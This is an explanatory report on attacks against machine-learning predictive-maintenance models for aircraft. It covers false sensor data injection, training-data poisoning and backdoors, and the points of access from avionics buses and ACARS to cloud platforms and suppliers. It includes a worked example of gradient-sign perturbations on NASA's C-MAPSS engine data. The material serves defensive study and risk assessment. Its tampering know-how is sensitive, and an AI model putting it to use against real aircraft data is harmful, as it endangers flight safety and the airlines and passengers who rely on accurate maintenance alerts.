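# Attacks on machine-learning systems for aircraft maintenance: false sensor data and poisoned training data

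## What do learned maintenance models do, and what would it mean to attack one?

Predictive maintenance means servicing a part when data suggest that it is close to failing, instead of at fixed intervals or after it breaks. On aircraft, the data come mostly from sensors that measure temperatures, pressures, vibration, shaft speeds and valve positions in the engines and other systems. Airlines and manufacturers analyse the readings with software, some of which now uses machine-learning models. These models learn from past records how a failing part differs from a healthy one, so an engineer doesn't have to write the rule. Someone able to alter the readings or the past records could change what such a model reports. Researchers have tried this in experiments, mostly on simulated engines from NASA.

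### When to service a part

Airlines worldwide spent around $69 billion on maintenance, repair and overhaul in 2018, about 9% of their operating costs, according to *Predictive Maintenance Analytics and Implementation for Aircraft* (Stanton, Munir and colleagues, 2022). The oldest approach is to repair things once they fail. This uses each part's full life, but failures happen at unpredictable times and places. In fixed-interval maintenance, also known as preventive maintenance, mechanics inspect or replace a part after a set number of flights, hours or months. Engineers choose the interval from tests and experience. Mechanics therefore remove many parts that still have useful life left.

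In condition-based maintenance, mechanics act on an individual part when its vibration level or another measured value passes a limit. Predictive maintenance software also uses the trend in that value to estimate how long it will take to reach the limit, so the airline can order the spare and book the hangar in advance.

Condition-based and predictive maintenance overlap in practice. Stanton and colleagues define predictive maintenance as regular monitoring plus a trigger condition, which is close to condition-based maintenance. A spokesperson for the engine maker GE Aerospace told Careless (2025), in *Predictive Engine Maintenance*, that its fleet support teams were still moving from condition-based to predictive work. Neither has replaced scheduled maintenance. Stanton and colleagues judge a mixture of strategies the most reliable, so a model's prediction is normally one input among several.

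### Who runs these systems

Many of the largest systems belong to engine and airframe manufacturers, which offer them to airlines as a service. GE Aerospace says in *Collaborative Insight*, a description of its monitoring service, that it continuously monitors more than 44,000 commercial engines. Each year it handles 114 million flight records and sends airlines over 18,000 "customer notification reports" recommending maintenance. That is roughly one report for every 6,300 flight records, so the event these systems look for is rare. Pratt & Whitney told Careless that it manages the health of more than 11,000 engines for over 140 customers. MTU Maintenance, an independent German engine repair company, also sells airlines its own trend monitoring.

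Airbus said its Skywise data platform had over 12,000 connected aircraft when it made Skywise a separate subsidiary in April (Airbus, 2026). The same month, it announced that the US airline JetBlue would adopt Skywise's predictive service for its A320-family and A220 aircraft (Airbus, 2026). On October 20, Boeing launched Dataliner, an AI maintenance platform built with Microsoft (Comoglio, 2026, *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft*).

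These counts come from the vendors and show how many aircraft are connected. An aircraft that sends data to Skywise does not necessarily have a learned model monitoring any particular part.

### From the sensor to the work order

On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, each engine supplies hot compressed air, called bleed air, to other aircraft systems, and the fan air modulating valve regulates the flow of cooling air that keeps the bleed air below 390 °F. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (Sindewald, Latini and Rice, 2025) traces the readings from that valve. Sensors measure bleed pressure, bleed temperature and the valve's position. A controller sends these readings over a standard aircraft data link to the flight data acquisition unit, a computer that collects readings from across the aircraft. The readings then go to several onboard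 recording systems and leave the aircraft by satellite, Wi-Fi or cellular connection.

How soon the data reaches the ground depends on the kind of recording. The aircraft condition monitoring system produces short reports, often called snapshots, which contain a limited set of values. It sends them by satellite during the flight, so people on the ground can receive an alert almost at once. The quick access recorder stores a larger set of values throughout the flight, typically once a second, so a three-hour flight yields about 10,800 readings per sensor. Files this large are sent after the aircraft lands, and Sindewald and colleagues give a typical delay of one to two days for transmission and processing. Newer aircraft such as the 737 MAX also carry a system that can select high-resolution data on board and send it in flight.

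Engineers tend to develop an alert on full-flight data, which shows faults most clearly, and then rebuild it to use the smaller in-flight reports so that warnings come sooner. Boeing developed its valve alert this way. The supplier had traced most failures to a tearing seal in the valve's actuator. Boeing first wrote ground software that recognised the early stage of a tear in full-flight recordings, then built a version that runs on onboard data and gives the same warning without the delay.

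On the ground, software converts the raw binary recording into engineering units such as degrees and pounds per square inch, and stores it in a database. According to Military Aerospace's *Airbus forms unified Skywise subsidiary to unify data analytics and flight operations*, Skywise keeps sensor data, maintenance records and flight operations information together in the cloud, and Airbus analyses them with models trained on fleet-wide data. Before a model runs, software usually condenses the readings into more informative quantities. One of these is exhaust gas temperature margin, which appears alongside fan vibration in GE Aerospace's *Fleet Monitor X* (2024). It is the difference between the highest exhaust temperature the manufacturer allows and the highest the engine would reach at full-power take-off on a hot day, and it shrinks as the engine wears.

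If the model's output passes some threshold, the system raises an alert for people to review. AIN's *GE Aerospace Expands Scope of Artificial Intelligence Support* (2024) reported that GE engineers watch engine data around the clock at centres in Cincinnati and Shanghai and discuss findings with the airline's engine specialists. The airline decides what to do, and Boeing describes even responding to an alert as the customer's choice. An airline engineer may accept the alert, reject it or let it expire. If the engineer accepts it, a mechanic receives a work order to inspect or replace the part. What the mechanic finds, and what the repair shop finds when it takes the part apart, can then be added to the database as evidence of whether the alert was right, and future models may learn from that evidence.

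Many alerts along this path involve no machine learning. Sindewald and colleagues describe a catalogue of thousands of alerts and mention learned ones only to warn that their accuracy drifts over time. Pratt & Whitney's service compares flight data with the performance expected from physics, and its representative said it also uses "some" artificial intelligence. False readings can defeat fixed rules too, since an alert set for a certain temperature won't trigger if the recorded temperature is too low. Two kinds of attack apply only to learned models. An attacker can calculate small changes to the data that exploit what the model has learned, or corrupt the examples from which it learns.

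### Three kinds of model

A predictor of remaining useful life estimates the number of flights or operating cycles that a part will last before someone must repair or replace it. One cycle is one unit of operation, usually treated as one flight. If an engine fails at cycle T, its true remaining useful life at an earlier cycle t is

y(t) = T − t

Nobody knows T while the engine is still flying. The model therefore takes a sensor window, a block of readings from several sensors over recent cycles, and returns an estimate ŷ(t). A window of 30 cycles and 21 sensors contains 630 numbers. This is a regression model because its output is a number on a continuous scale. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its estimates come close to the true values for engines that have already failed.

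Researchers commonly grade such predictors by root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical prediction error that gives large errors extra weight. For N predictions,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

If four predictions miss by 5, 5, 5 and 25 cycles, the average miss is 10 cycles, but the RMSE is 13.2 because squaring gives the largest miss more weight.

RMSE does not show whether an attack would change an airline's maintenance decisions. Suppose an airline schedules an engine for removal once its estimated remaining life falls to 30 cycles. An attacker who lowers the estimate from 120 cycles to 90 causes a 30-cycle error but does not affect that decision. Raising the estimate from 28 cycles to 33 causes an error of only 5 cycles, but it prevents the removal from being scheduled. An attack that doubles a model's RMSE may therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on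 when in the engine's life the errors occur.

Fault classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers, which might be faults, such as a worn compressor or a worn fan, or stages of wear. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) describes several studies that sort engine readings into four stages: normal wear, a transition where degradation becomes noticeable, accelerated wear and failure. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it makes the classifier choose a different answer from the list.

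An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. A common design predicts each reading from the others and raises an alert when the measured value differs too much from the prediction. Anomaly detectors suit aviation because developers can train them on records from healthy parts, which airlines have in large numbers, with few or no records of failures. But the detector doesn't identify the cause of an alert, which could be a failing bearing, a broken sensor, or a healthy engine on an unusual route.

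### C-MAPSS, the simulated engines behind most experiments

Researchers need complete histories of engines running to failure but can rarely get them. Airlines remove parts long before they fail, and manufacturers are reluctant to publish data on the failures that do occur, partly for legal reasons. In 2008, NASA provided simulated data instead, using C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a computer model of a large turbofan engine, the type that powers most airliners. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe the method in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008). They gave each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear, made parts of it lose efficiency and airflow at an exponential rate, and recorded the simulated sensor readings.

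NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes a plain text file in which each row covers one cycle of one engine. The 26 columns give the engine's number, the cycle, three operating settings and 21 sensor measurements with added noise. Each history in the training set continues until the engine fails. Those in the test set stop some time earlier, and the task is to predict how many cycles remain before failure.

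NASA published four subsets of differing difficulty. The simplest, FD001, has 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all at sea level under a single operating condition and all with one type of fault, a deteriorating high-pressure compressor. The other subsets have up to six operating conditions, a second type of fault in the fan, or both. FD001 is also the most popular, which Ramasso and Saxena attribute to its simplicity. Of the 40 publications they reviewed, 22 used FD001 and only three used FD004, which has both the additional operating conditions and the second fault. Because FD001 is the easiest subset, results on it may make an attack, a defence or the model itself look more effective than it would on the others.

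The simulation omits much of what an airline's data contain. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021), which introduced a more realistic successor called N-CMAPSS, lists two main gaps. The original data represent flight by at most six snapshots of steady cruise, with no climb or descent. Faults also begin independently of how hard the engine has worked, so a model can learn how a fault grows but not to predict when it will start.

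N-CMAPSS addresses both problems. It uses flight conditions recorded on a real commercial jet as inputs to the simulator, and it makes the onset of a fault depend on the energy that has passed through each component. In one subset, an engine on long flights begins to deteriorate abnormally after 19 cycles and an engine on short flights after 36. The data is still simulated, however, and its 128 engines have far shorter lives than airline engines, which commonly stay on the wing for thousands of flights. The level of sensor noise was also chosen from published measurement uncertainties because no real noise data was available. This matters for attacks because the ordinary noise in a signal helps determine how large a false change can be before it stands out.

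Other omissions come from the benchmark's purpose. Engines attract most of the research because their data are public, while Stanton and colleagues found no public aircraft data for hydraulics. C-MAPSS also has no missing transmissions, swapped sensors or half-completed maintenance records. It leaves out the equipment between the sensor and the model, and the engineer who might look at a strange prediction and decide to ignore it.

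### Two places to attack and two harmful results

The definitions in general use come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates those that occur while a model is learning from those that occur once it is in use. An attacker can therefore target a maintenance model's training data or the readings it receives at prediction time.

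False data injection means replacing or altering sensor readings before they reach the model. A crude injection can add a constant to a temperature, freeze a signal, or substitute an old recording from a healthy engine for the current readings. In a calculated attack, the attacker works out a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that moves the model's output as far as possible. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion, and its definition requires the altered input to stay similar to the original. A crude injection may differ greatly from the original, and simple range checks have a better chance of catching it.

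Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something false. A training example for a maintenance model pairs a sensor history with a label stating what happened to the component, and an attacker could change either. The label may rest on a logbook entry or a workshop report, so an attacker could poison the data without tampering with a sensor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the model learns from poisoned data and that changes its output only when a chosen pattern appears. Backdoors require more access than other attacks because the attacker has to plant the rule during training and later insert the pattern into live readings.

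The two attacks also differ in how many engines they affect and how long they last. A false reading affects the predictions for one engine, and the attacker has to keep supplying false readings to maintain the deception. Poisoned training data can affect the predictions for every engine the model monitors, until someone retrains the model on clean data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate exactly how the output responds to a change in each reading. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design, and point out that these attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box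 attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This argument fits a public online service better than aircraft maintenance, where the ordinary users are airline and manufacturer staff with accounts on a private system. An outsider would have to break in before sending a query. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity and start from an attacker who already controls the data. In experiments on C-MAPSS, researchers get this control by editing a text file.

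Whatever the method, the harm is either a missed alert, in which the model reports a failing part as healthy, or a false alert, in which it reports a healthy part as failing. The table gives a hypothetical aviation example for each combination of method and harm.

| Point of attack | Missed alert | False alert |
|---|---|---|
| Readings at prediction time (false data injection) | An attacker alters the readings from an engine with a worn compressor. The model estimates 80 remaining cycles when 15 remain, and the airline schedules no inspection. | An attacker raises the recorded exhaust temperature of a sound engine. The model reports rapid wear, and the airline takes the aircraft out of service to look for it. |
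| Training data (poisoning) | An attacker relabels records of torn valve seals as normal. The retrained model ignores that fault on every aircraft it monitors. | An attacker labels records of healthy valves as close to failure. The retrained model recommends replacing sound valves across the fleet. |

Both kinds of error also occur without an attacker. GE's spokesperson told Careless that the company had halved its false alerts over the past decade and raised its detection rate by 45%, which implies that the older methods missed a fair number of faults. Sindewald and colleagues warn that a redesigned component can make an alert obsolete and that gaps in the data can make a good alert look bad. An experiment therefore has to compare a model's errors under attack with its ordinary errors, and an engineer who meets a puzzling alert in service has to rule out several innocent explanations before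 suspecting sabotage.

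## Where could an attacker change the data, and has anyone done it?

To mislead a maintenance model, an attacker has to change either the data travelling from the sensor to the model or the records used to train it. Researchers have altered data passing between real Boeing 737 computers on a test bench, and US government auditors found that text messages between aircraft and the ground can be forged. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an attack on a maintenance model in service.

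The routes differ in the access an attacker needs and in how many aircraft one intrusion could affect. The estimates of that number below are based on how the data moves, because there is no real attack to measure.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Aircraft one intrusion could affect | Data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and wiring | Hands on the engine or airframe | One, often only one of its engines | Live readings, and training data if the airline keeps them |
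| Aircraft data buses | Hands on the avionics, usually while the aircraft is parked | One | The same |
| Radio links | A transmitter in range of the receiver | One for each forged report | The same |
| Download and ground equipment | A login, or a job handling the equipment | From one aircraft to an airline's fleet | Both |
| Cloud platforms | A privileged account or a break-in | An airline's fleet, possibly several airlines' | Both, and perhaps the model itself |
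| Suppliers and repair shops | Normal business access to parts, software or repair records | Every aircraft with the part or software | Mainly training labels |
| Insiders | Whatever the job allows | From one aircraft to a whole fleet | Depends on the job |

Live readings can become training data, because airlines and manufacturers store them and may train the next model on them. One aircraft contributes very little, since a single engine is about 0.002% of the 44,000 that GE Aerospace monitors. Records of confirmed failures are much scarcer. If a model learned to recognise a fault from 50 confirmed cases, an attacker could corrupt a tenth of them by changing five labels in a workshop database, without going near an aircraft.

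The stage at which an attacker changes the data also limits how precisely they can shape it. An attacker working from the aircraft would have to interfere with 21 signals over 30 flights to control every number in a window of 30 cycles and 21 sensors. Someone with permission to edit the database could change the same numbers in one session. In the C-MAPSS experiments, researchers edit a file, so the experiments resemble an intrusion on the ground much more than a device on an aircraft.

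### Sensors and wiring

To change a reading at its source, an attacker would have to get to the engine and swap or damage a sensor or interfere with its wiring. Airport fences, staff badges and the mechanic's signature for each job are the main protections against this.

The engine's design also makes it harder to falsify data at the sensor. Electronic controllers on modern jet engines have two channels and compare duplicate readings of the quantities they use to regulate the engine. A false value at one of these sensors may trigger a fault message or change how the engine runs, and the crew could notice either. Sensors used only for monitoring may have no duplicate. Changing a reading after the controller has used it affects only the record, so the engine runs normally and the crew has nothing to notice.

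### Aircraft data buses

A data bus is the wiring that carries digital readings between units on an aircraft. Many airliners use the ARINC 429 standard, which dates from 1977 and has no message authentication, so a receiving unit cannot check that data came from the right sender.

In August 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College presented *Design and Implementation of a Physical Implant Attack on the Boeing 737* at the USENIX Security Symposium. As Patringenaru reports in *Researchers Use a Physical Device to Take Over Electronics* (2026), their small device took over communication between the flight management computer and the computer that displays its information to the pilots. The flight management computer controls the flight path and supplies figures for take-off. The researchers changed the route and altered weight, balance and temperature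 data in ways that could make a take-off unsafe.

The attack requires physical access to the electronics bay under the aircraft's nose, at a gate or in a hangar. The researchers estimate that, after much planning and engineering, fitting the device would take less than 60 seconds. They tested the attack on a bench made of real 737 parts and software. After telling Boeing about the weakness in 2020, they did further tests in the company's laboratory. They did not try the attack on an operating aircraft.

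According to Ryan (2026), *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack*, the paper's findings cover the 737 Next Generation and MAX, which make up more than 95% of active 737s. But each aircraft would need its own device. According to Tech Brew's *A $100 gadget researchers say could reroute a 737*, the device costs about $100, and many airport staff routinely work within reach of the bay. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than access and expertise.

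Boeing told Wired magazine that it had reviewed the relevant designs and installations. Ryan quotes Boeing's view that existing layers of protection "significantly limit the feasibility and risk of real-world attacks". Boeing didn't dispute the laboratory result in that reply. It and the researchers disagree about whether someone could get a minute alone with the equipment, and whether the crew would catch the changes. The researchers accept that pilots could take manual control and that other displays would still show some correct information. But the device suppressed some signs of the changes, and pilots can only override a change they have noticed. Boeing's published statement doesn't describe its protections in enough detail for an outsider to judge them.

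The researchers altered only values for flight planning and take-off, not maintenance readings. Data for maintenance models often travels over the same kind of bus, so the lack of authentication matters there too. But each ARINC 429 link has a single transmitting unit, so a device on one link could alter only what that unit sends, and the computer that collects maintenance data receives data from many units. To falsify a trend, an attacker would also have to leave the device in place for weeks, and a mechanic might find it in that time.

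The researchers suggest removing or blocking the connector they used, which would eliminate one point of access on one type of aircraft. They also propose better electrical isolation, software to detect the device and, eventually, authentication. Authentication would also protect maintenance readings, provided the unit that sends them has not been compromised.

Detection may be possible without replacing the bus. Gilboa-Markevich and Wool developed a method that recognises an intruder from changes in the signal's electrical properties. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024) found no other earlier study of ARINC 429 security. The method has had little testing, so it is far from routine use on airliners.

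An older warning came closer to maintenance data. In July 2019, the security company Rapid7 published research on the security of small aircraft that use the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a type of wiring also common in cars (*New Research*, 2019). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then warned in *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics* that an attacker with unsupervised physical access could falsify engine telemetry, as well as altitude, airspeed and angle-of-attack readings.

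Flying's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft* reports that the official advice to owners was mainly to secure their aircraft and make sure nobody could tamper with the avionics during servicing. The alert established that false engine readings on a bus were a realistic concern in 2019. But it concerned light aircraft, most of which lack anything like an airline's fleet monitoring, so a false reading would be more likely to mislead a pilot than a maintenance model.

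### Radio links

Aircraft and ground systems exchange short text messages through the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS). *Triton*, a paper by Crow, Farinholt and colleagues on an earlier avionics test bench, describes its use for messages between an aircraft and its airline. Air traffic controllers and pilots use another system, Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC), for clearances and replies.

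The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 21, 2026) that weaknesses in authentication, encryption and protocol design could let outsiders intercept or forge aviation text messages. A forged message cancelling a flight's clearance, for example, could cause delays or a safety problem. GAO made nine recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026) identifies ACARS and CPDLC as the systems without authentication.

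ACARS commonly carries maintenance data, including automatic fault messages and the short condition-monitoring reports that aircraft send in flight. Air France Flight 447 sent 24 maintenance messages over ACARS in the minutes before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and these gave investigators some of their first evidence. In *Sliding into the Flight Deck's DMs*, Ziazi, Aleem and colleagues (2026) studied practical attacks on CPDLC, which carries air traffic control messages. Their work is relevant to pilots and controllers but has no direct consequence for maintenance.

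A forged maintenance report would have to travel from the aircraft to the ground, the opposite direction from a forged clearance, and pass as a message from a particular aircraft. Weak authentication makes this plausible, but that is an inference from GAO's finding, which is about the safety of flight operations. The forger would need a transmitter in range of a receiving station and would have to know what that airline's reports look like, which they could learn by intercepting and reading genuine ones.

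An airline could check for such a forgery by comparing the in-flight report with the full-flight recording, which usually reaches the ground over a separate, encrypted connection. But the recording arrives a day or two later, and a false report could mislead the airline until then. An airline whose alert uses only in-flight reports might not make the comparison.

The FAA would be unlikely to catch the transmission. Its officials told GAO that they have no round-the-clock monitoring and lack specialised tools to detect spoofing (forged signals) as it happens. They investigate after someone reports a problem. A pilot confused by a false navigation signal will usually report it, but a false engine report may go unnoticed.

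### Download and ground equipment

On aircraft that don't send the full recording automatically, a technician collects a memory card and copies its contents. Someone with that job could alter recordings from a few aircraft at a time. An intruder on the airline's network might reach the server that receives recordings from the whole fleet.

A single change could also spread through the conversion software, which relies on a table for each aircraft type. An error in that table would shift a reading on every aircraft that depends on it. Such errors also happen by accident. An engineer has a fair chance of noticing a uniform shift across a fleet, because it looks odd on a chart, but may well attribute it to a software fault.

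Airlines can protect recordings with logins, separate networks and logs of who changed what. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. A digital signature is stronger because making one requires a secret key. If the aircraft signed each recording, the airline could tell whether anyone had changed it later. A signature would not protect against a false sensor or a device on the bus, because the readings would already be false when the aircraft recorded them.

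Boeing and security specialists have also disagreed about onboard equipment that handles maintenance files. In 2019, a researcher at the security company IOActive reported flaws in a Boeing 787 network component that supports crew information and maintenance functions. In *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, the security specialist Schneier quoted Boeing's reply that the scenarios could not affect "any critical or essential airplane system" and that IOActive had examined only one part of the network. He wrote that he would bet money Boeing was wrong.

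The 787 dispute was about whether an attacker could get from that component to the flight controls. A maintenance record may not count as critical or essential, so it could have been exposed even if Boeing was right about the flight controls. IOActive had no complete aircraft to test, and its work didn't settle whether an attacker could reach either the flight controls or the record.

### Cloud platforms

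An intruder in a cloud platform could affect more aircraft than one at any earlier stage. The numbers of connected aircraft and engines that Airbus and GE Aerospace publish are an upper limit on how many an intruder could reach. An airline engineer's stolen account should give access only to that airline's data, perhaps without permission to edit the readings. An administrator's account at the manufacturer could give access to far more, possibly including the trained model. An attacker could then copy the model, which makes the cloud platform the most realistic setting for the white-box attacks that researchers run on C-MAPSS.

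The usual protections are two-step login, narrow permissions, encryption, activity logs and old copies of the data. Vendors rarely publish the details, so it is hard to judge from outside how well a particular platform applies them. Biometric Update's coverage of GAO's July 2026 audit, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, lists poor patching, exposed systems and default passwords among the weaknesses behind reported aviation incidents. The audit examined how two US agencies manage cybersecurity for interconnected aviation systems. It did not test Skywise or its competitors, and a large manufacturer may well have better security than the average victim of those incidents.

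### Suppliers and insiders

A supplier that repairs parts could add false training data without breaking into any system, because its repair reports may become training labels. The effect depends on the supplier's share of the work. If one supplier repairs every valve of a given type, as can happen with specialised parts, its reports may be the only evidence available.

Attackers could also change data through suppliers' software. GAO's October 2020 report *Aviation Cybersecurity* lists insecure supply chains and malicious software uploads among the ways attackers might compromise avionics. A corrupted software update for a sensor controller could alter live readings on every aircraft that received it. Manufacturers test and control these updates closely because sensor controllers often perform other functions on the aircraft.

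People have falsified aviation maintenance records for money. In 2023, airlines and regulators learned that AOG Technics, a London parts dealer, had sold engine parts with forged certificates, and airlines had to take engines out of service to replace the parts. The forgeries were meant to deceive buyers and didn't involve machine learning, but the case is evidence that a supplier's false records can spread across several countries before anyone checks them against the originals.

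Employees may have the easiest access. A mechanic can write a false finding in a logbook, though usually for only a few aircraft. A data engineer who prepares training records might change thousands of labels, and an administrator might alter the logs that would show those changes. Airlines and manufacturers can require a second person to approve changes, and can keep the logs where the administrator cannot edit them. These measures also catch mistakes, which are probably much more common than sabotage.

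### What the incident record contains

Most known attacks on aviation companies involve theft or disruption. Qantas said in July 2025 that thieves had taken the personal details of 5.7 million customers from a platform that one of its call centres used. Theft doesn't alter the original data, but it can help an attacker change data later if the thief obtains passwords, a copy of a model or a description of an airline's systems.

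In September 2025, ransomware hit check-in and boarding software from Collins Aerospace, a large aviation supplier, and airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin switched to manual procedures. ClearanceJobs (2026) mentions this attack and a 2024 attack on the Port of Seattle, which runs the city's main airport. Collins also sells predictive maintenance software, but nothing disclosed by its parent company, RTX, pointed to altered maintenance data. RTX told investors that the affected check-in system ran on customers' networks, outside its own. The attack shows that an attack on one supplier's software can disrupt many airports within hours.

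Another incident, at Delta Air Lines in August 2026, has not been confirmed as tampering with maintenance data. *Delta Incident Puts Aviation Cybersecurity into Sharp Focus* (Holmes, 2026) links it to wider concern about security as airlines expand in-flight internet service. Some aircraft can send operational data over the same satellite connection that passengers use, so protecting maintenance data depends partly on keeping it separate from passenger traffic.

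Attackers have also sent aircraft false position data. In 2022, spoofed satellite navigation signals near Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. An aircraft may record a false position alongside its genuine engine readings, and a model that uses altitude or route as an input could then receive bad data even though nobody was targeting it.

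Corrupt data can also cause major disruption without an attacker. In January 2023, a damaged file in the US system that sends safety notices to pilots led to a nationwide ground stop and delayed nearly 10,000 flights. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, notes that the cause was a contractor's error. That failure was obvious within hours, but a maintenance database with a few wrong labels would keep working.

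In 2020, GAO knew of no successful cyberattack on an airliner's avionics. In 2026, Tech Brew found no public report of anyone hacking a commercial flight's computers. Both statements cover only what companies and governments have disclosed, and neither GAO nor Tech Brew was looking for altered maintenance data. GAO also made six recommendations to the FAA in 2020. The FAA rejected only one, which was to consider periodic independent testing of avionics on aircraft in service.

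Outside aviation, attackers have falsified sensor data to hide physical damage. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Stuxnet required extraordinary resources, and it attacked a control system that could destroy the machines directly, whereas a maintenance model has no such control over an engine.

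### Why tampering might go unnoticed

A successful attack on a maintenance model would look like an ordinary error. Ten false alerts added by an attacker would make up about one in 1,800 of the recommendations that GE Aerospace sends airlines in a year. Mechanics would inspect ten healthy parts, find nothing wrong and close the work orders, as they already do after other false alerts.

A missed alert leaves even less evidence of an attack. Mechanics may find the worn part at its next scheduled inspection, in which case the model simply didn't help. If the part breaks first, investigators will examine the part first. They might ask why the model gave no warning, but learned models also miss faults when nobody has tampered with them or their data.

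The evidence is also often split between companies. The manufacturer may hold the readings and the model, while the airline holds the part and the logbook. An airline that sees only the alert cannot tell whether the readings behind it were false. If false readings make a faulty engine look healthy, the manufacturer needs the mechanic's report to learn of the fault.

Comparing copies of the data would expose some attacks. If the original recording shows a high exhaust temperature and the database shows a normal one, the value changed between the two. The comparison works only while the airline still has the original, and it cannot reveal a change made on the aircraft before recording, because every copy will contain the same false number. Poisoned training data may have no effect until engineers retrain the model. If someone alters a label in March and the retraining happens in September,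 the access logs may be gone by then.

It's also possible that nobody has tried. Criminals can make money from ransomware and stolen customer records, but it's not obvious who would pay for a wrong forecast of compressor wear. The public record is consistent with no attacks, but it would look much the same if there had been a few careful ones.

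## How can small false sensor readings change a prediction of remaining life?

A model that predicts remaining useful life may take in more than a thousand readings at once, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large error. Using C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated engine data, researchers have shifted predictions by tens of cycles with altered readings that look much like the originals on a chart. In most of these experiments, the attacker controlled every sensor the model used, which would be difficult on a real aircraft.

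### A toy model with 1,120 inputs

A made-up model, much simpler than a neural network, is enough to show how the changes add up. It takes readings from 14 sensors over the last 80 cycles, or 1,120 inputs in total. Each input runs from 0, the lowest value the sensor normally gives, to 1, the highest. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁₂₀x₁₁₂₀

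Here ŷ is the predicted number of remaining cycles, b is a constant, the x's are the readings and the w's are the weights. Suppose every weight is +2 or −2. Moving one reading across its full range then changes the prediction by only two cycles, so no single reading has much effect on it.

Now suppose an attacker may change each reading by up to 0.01, or 1% of its range. This maximum is the perturbation limit, which researchers write as the Greek letter epsilon (ε). To raise the prediction, the attacker adds 0.01 to every reading with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every reading with a negative weight. Each change raises the prediction by 0.02 cycles, and together they raise it by

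1,120 × 2 × 0.01 = 22.4 cycles

An engine with 15 cycles left would appear to have 37.4, so an airline that schedules removal when the estimate falls to 30 cycles would leave it on the wing.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If the attacker tossed a coin to choose each direction, about half the changes would raise the prediction and half would lower it. They would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of

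√1,120 × 2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7 cycles

Knowing the signs of the weights therefore makes the attack about 33 times as strong. That advantage is the square root of the number of readings, so it grows with longer windows and more sensors. It shrinks when the attacker can reach only some of the readings:

| Readings the attacker can change | Number of readings | Shift from calculated changes | Typical shift from random changes |
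|---|---|---|---|
| 14 sensors, 80 cycles | 1,120 | 22.4 cycles | 0.7 cycles |
| 14 sensors, latest 20 cycles | 280 | 5.6 cycles | 0.3 cycles |
| 3 sensors, 80 cycles | 240 | 4.8 cycles | 0.3 cycles |
| 3 sensors, latest 20 cycles | 60 | 1.2 cycles | 0.2 cycles |

With only three sensors, the attacker would have to change each reading by almost 0.05 to get back to 22.4 cycles.

A constant offset has an effect between that of random noise and that of a calculated attack. If all 80 weights for one sensor have the same sign, adding 0.01 to every reading from that sensor shifts the prediction by 1.6 cycles. Random changes of the same size to those readings would typically shift it by about 0.2 cycles. The attacker doesn't need to know the individual weights, but if they guess the sign wrong, the prediction will move in the opposite direction from the one they intended.

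In a neural network, the effect of one reading depends on all the others, so the readings don't have fixed weights. Software can still calculate the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each reading would change the output. Close to the original readings, the network behaves much like the toy model with the gradient as its weights, but the comparison fails further away. For example, with a limit of 0.3, the toy model's prediction would shift by 672 cycles, nearly twice the life of the longest-lived training engine in FD001, the simplest C-MAPSS subset.

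### Small offsets on three sensors

The earliest of the turbofan experiments didn't use gradients. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) trained three kinds of neural network on FD001. The convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns in the sequence of readings. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit network (GRU) process the cycles in order and carry information forward from one to the next. The LSTM and GRU took windows of 80 cycles and the CNN took 100.

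The attack adds a false amount to a genuine reading and keeps the result within the sensor's permitted range:

Z = X + F, with Z_min ≤ Z ≤ Z_max

X is the genuine reading, F is the false amount and Z is the value the model receives. Mode and colleagues assumed that the attacker could find the limits in the manufacturer's data sheet. They altered the readings of only three of the 21 sensors, which they considered more realistic than altering all 21. The three sensors measured the outlet temperatures of the low-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine, and the outlet pressure of the high-pressure compressor.

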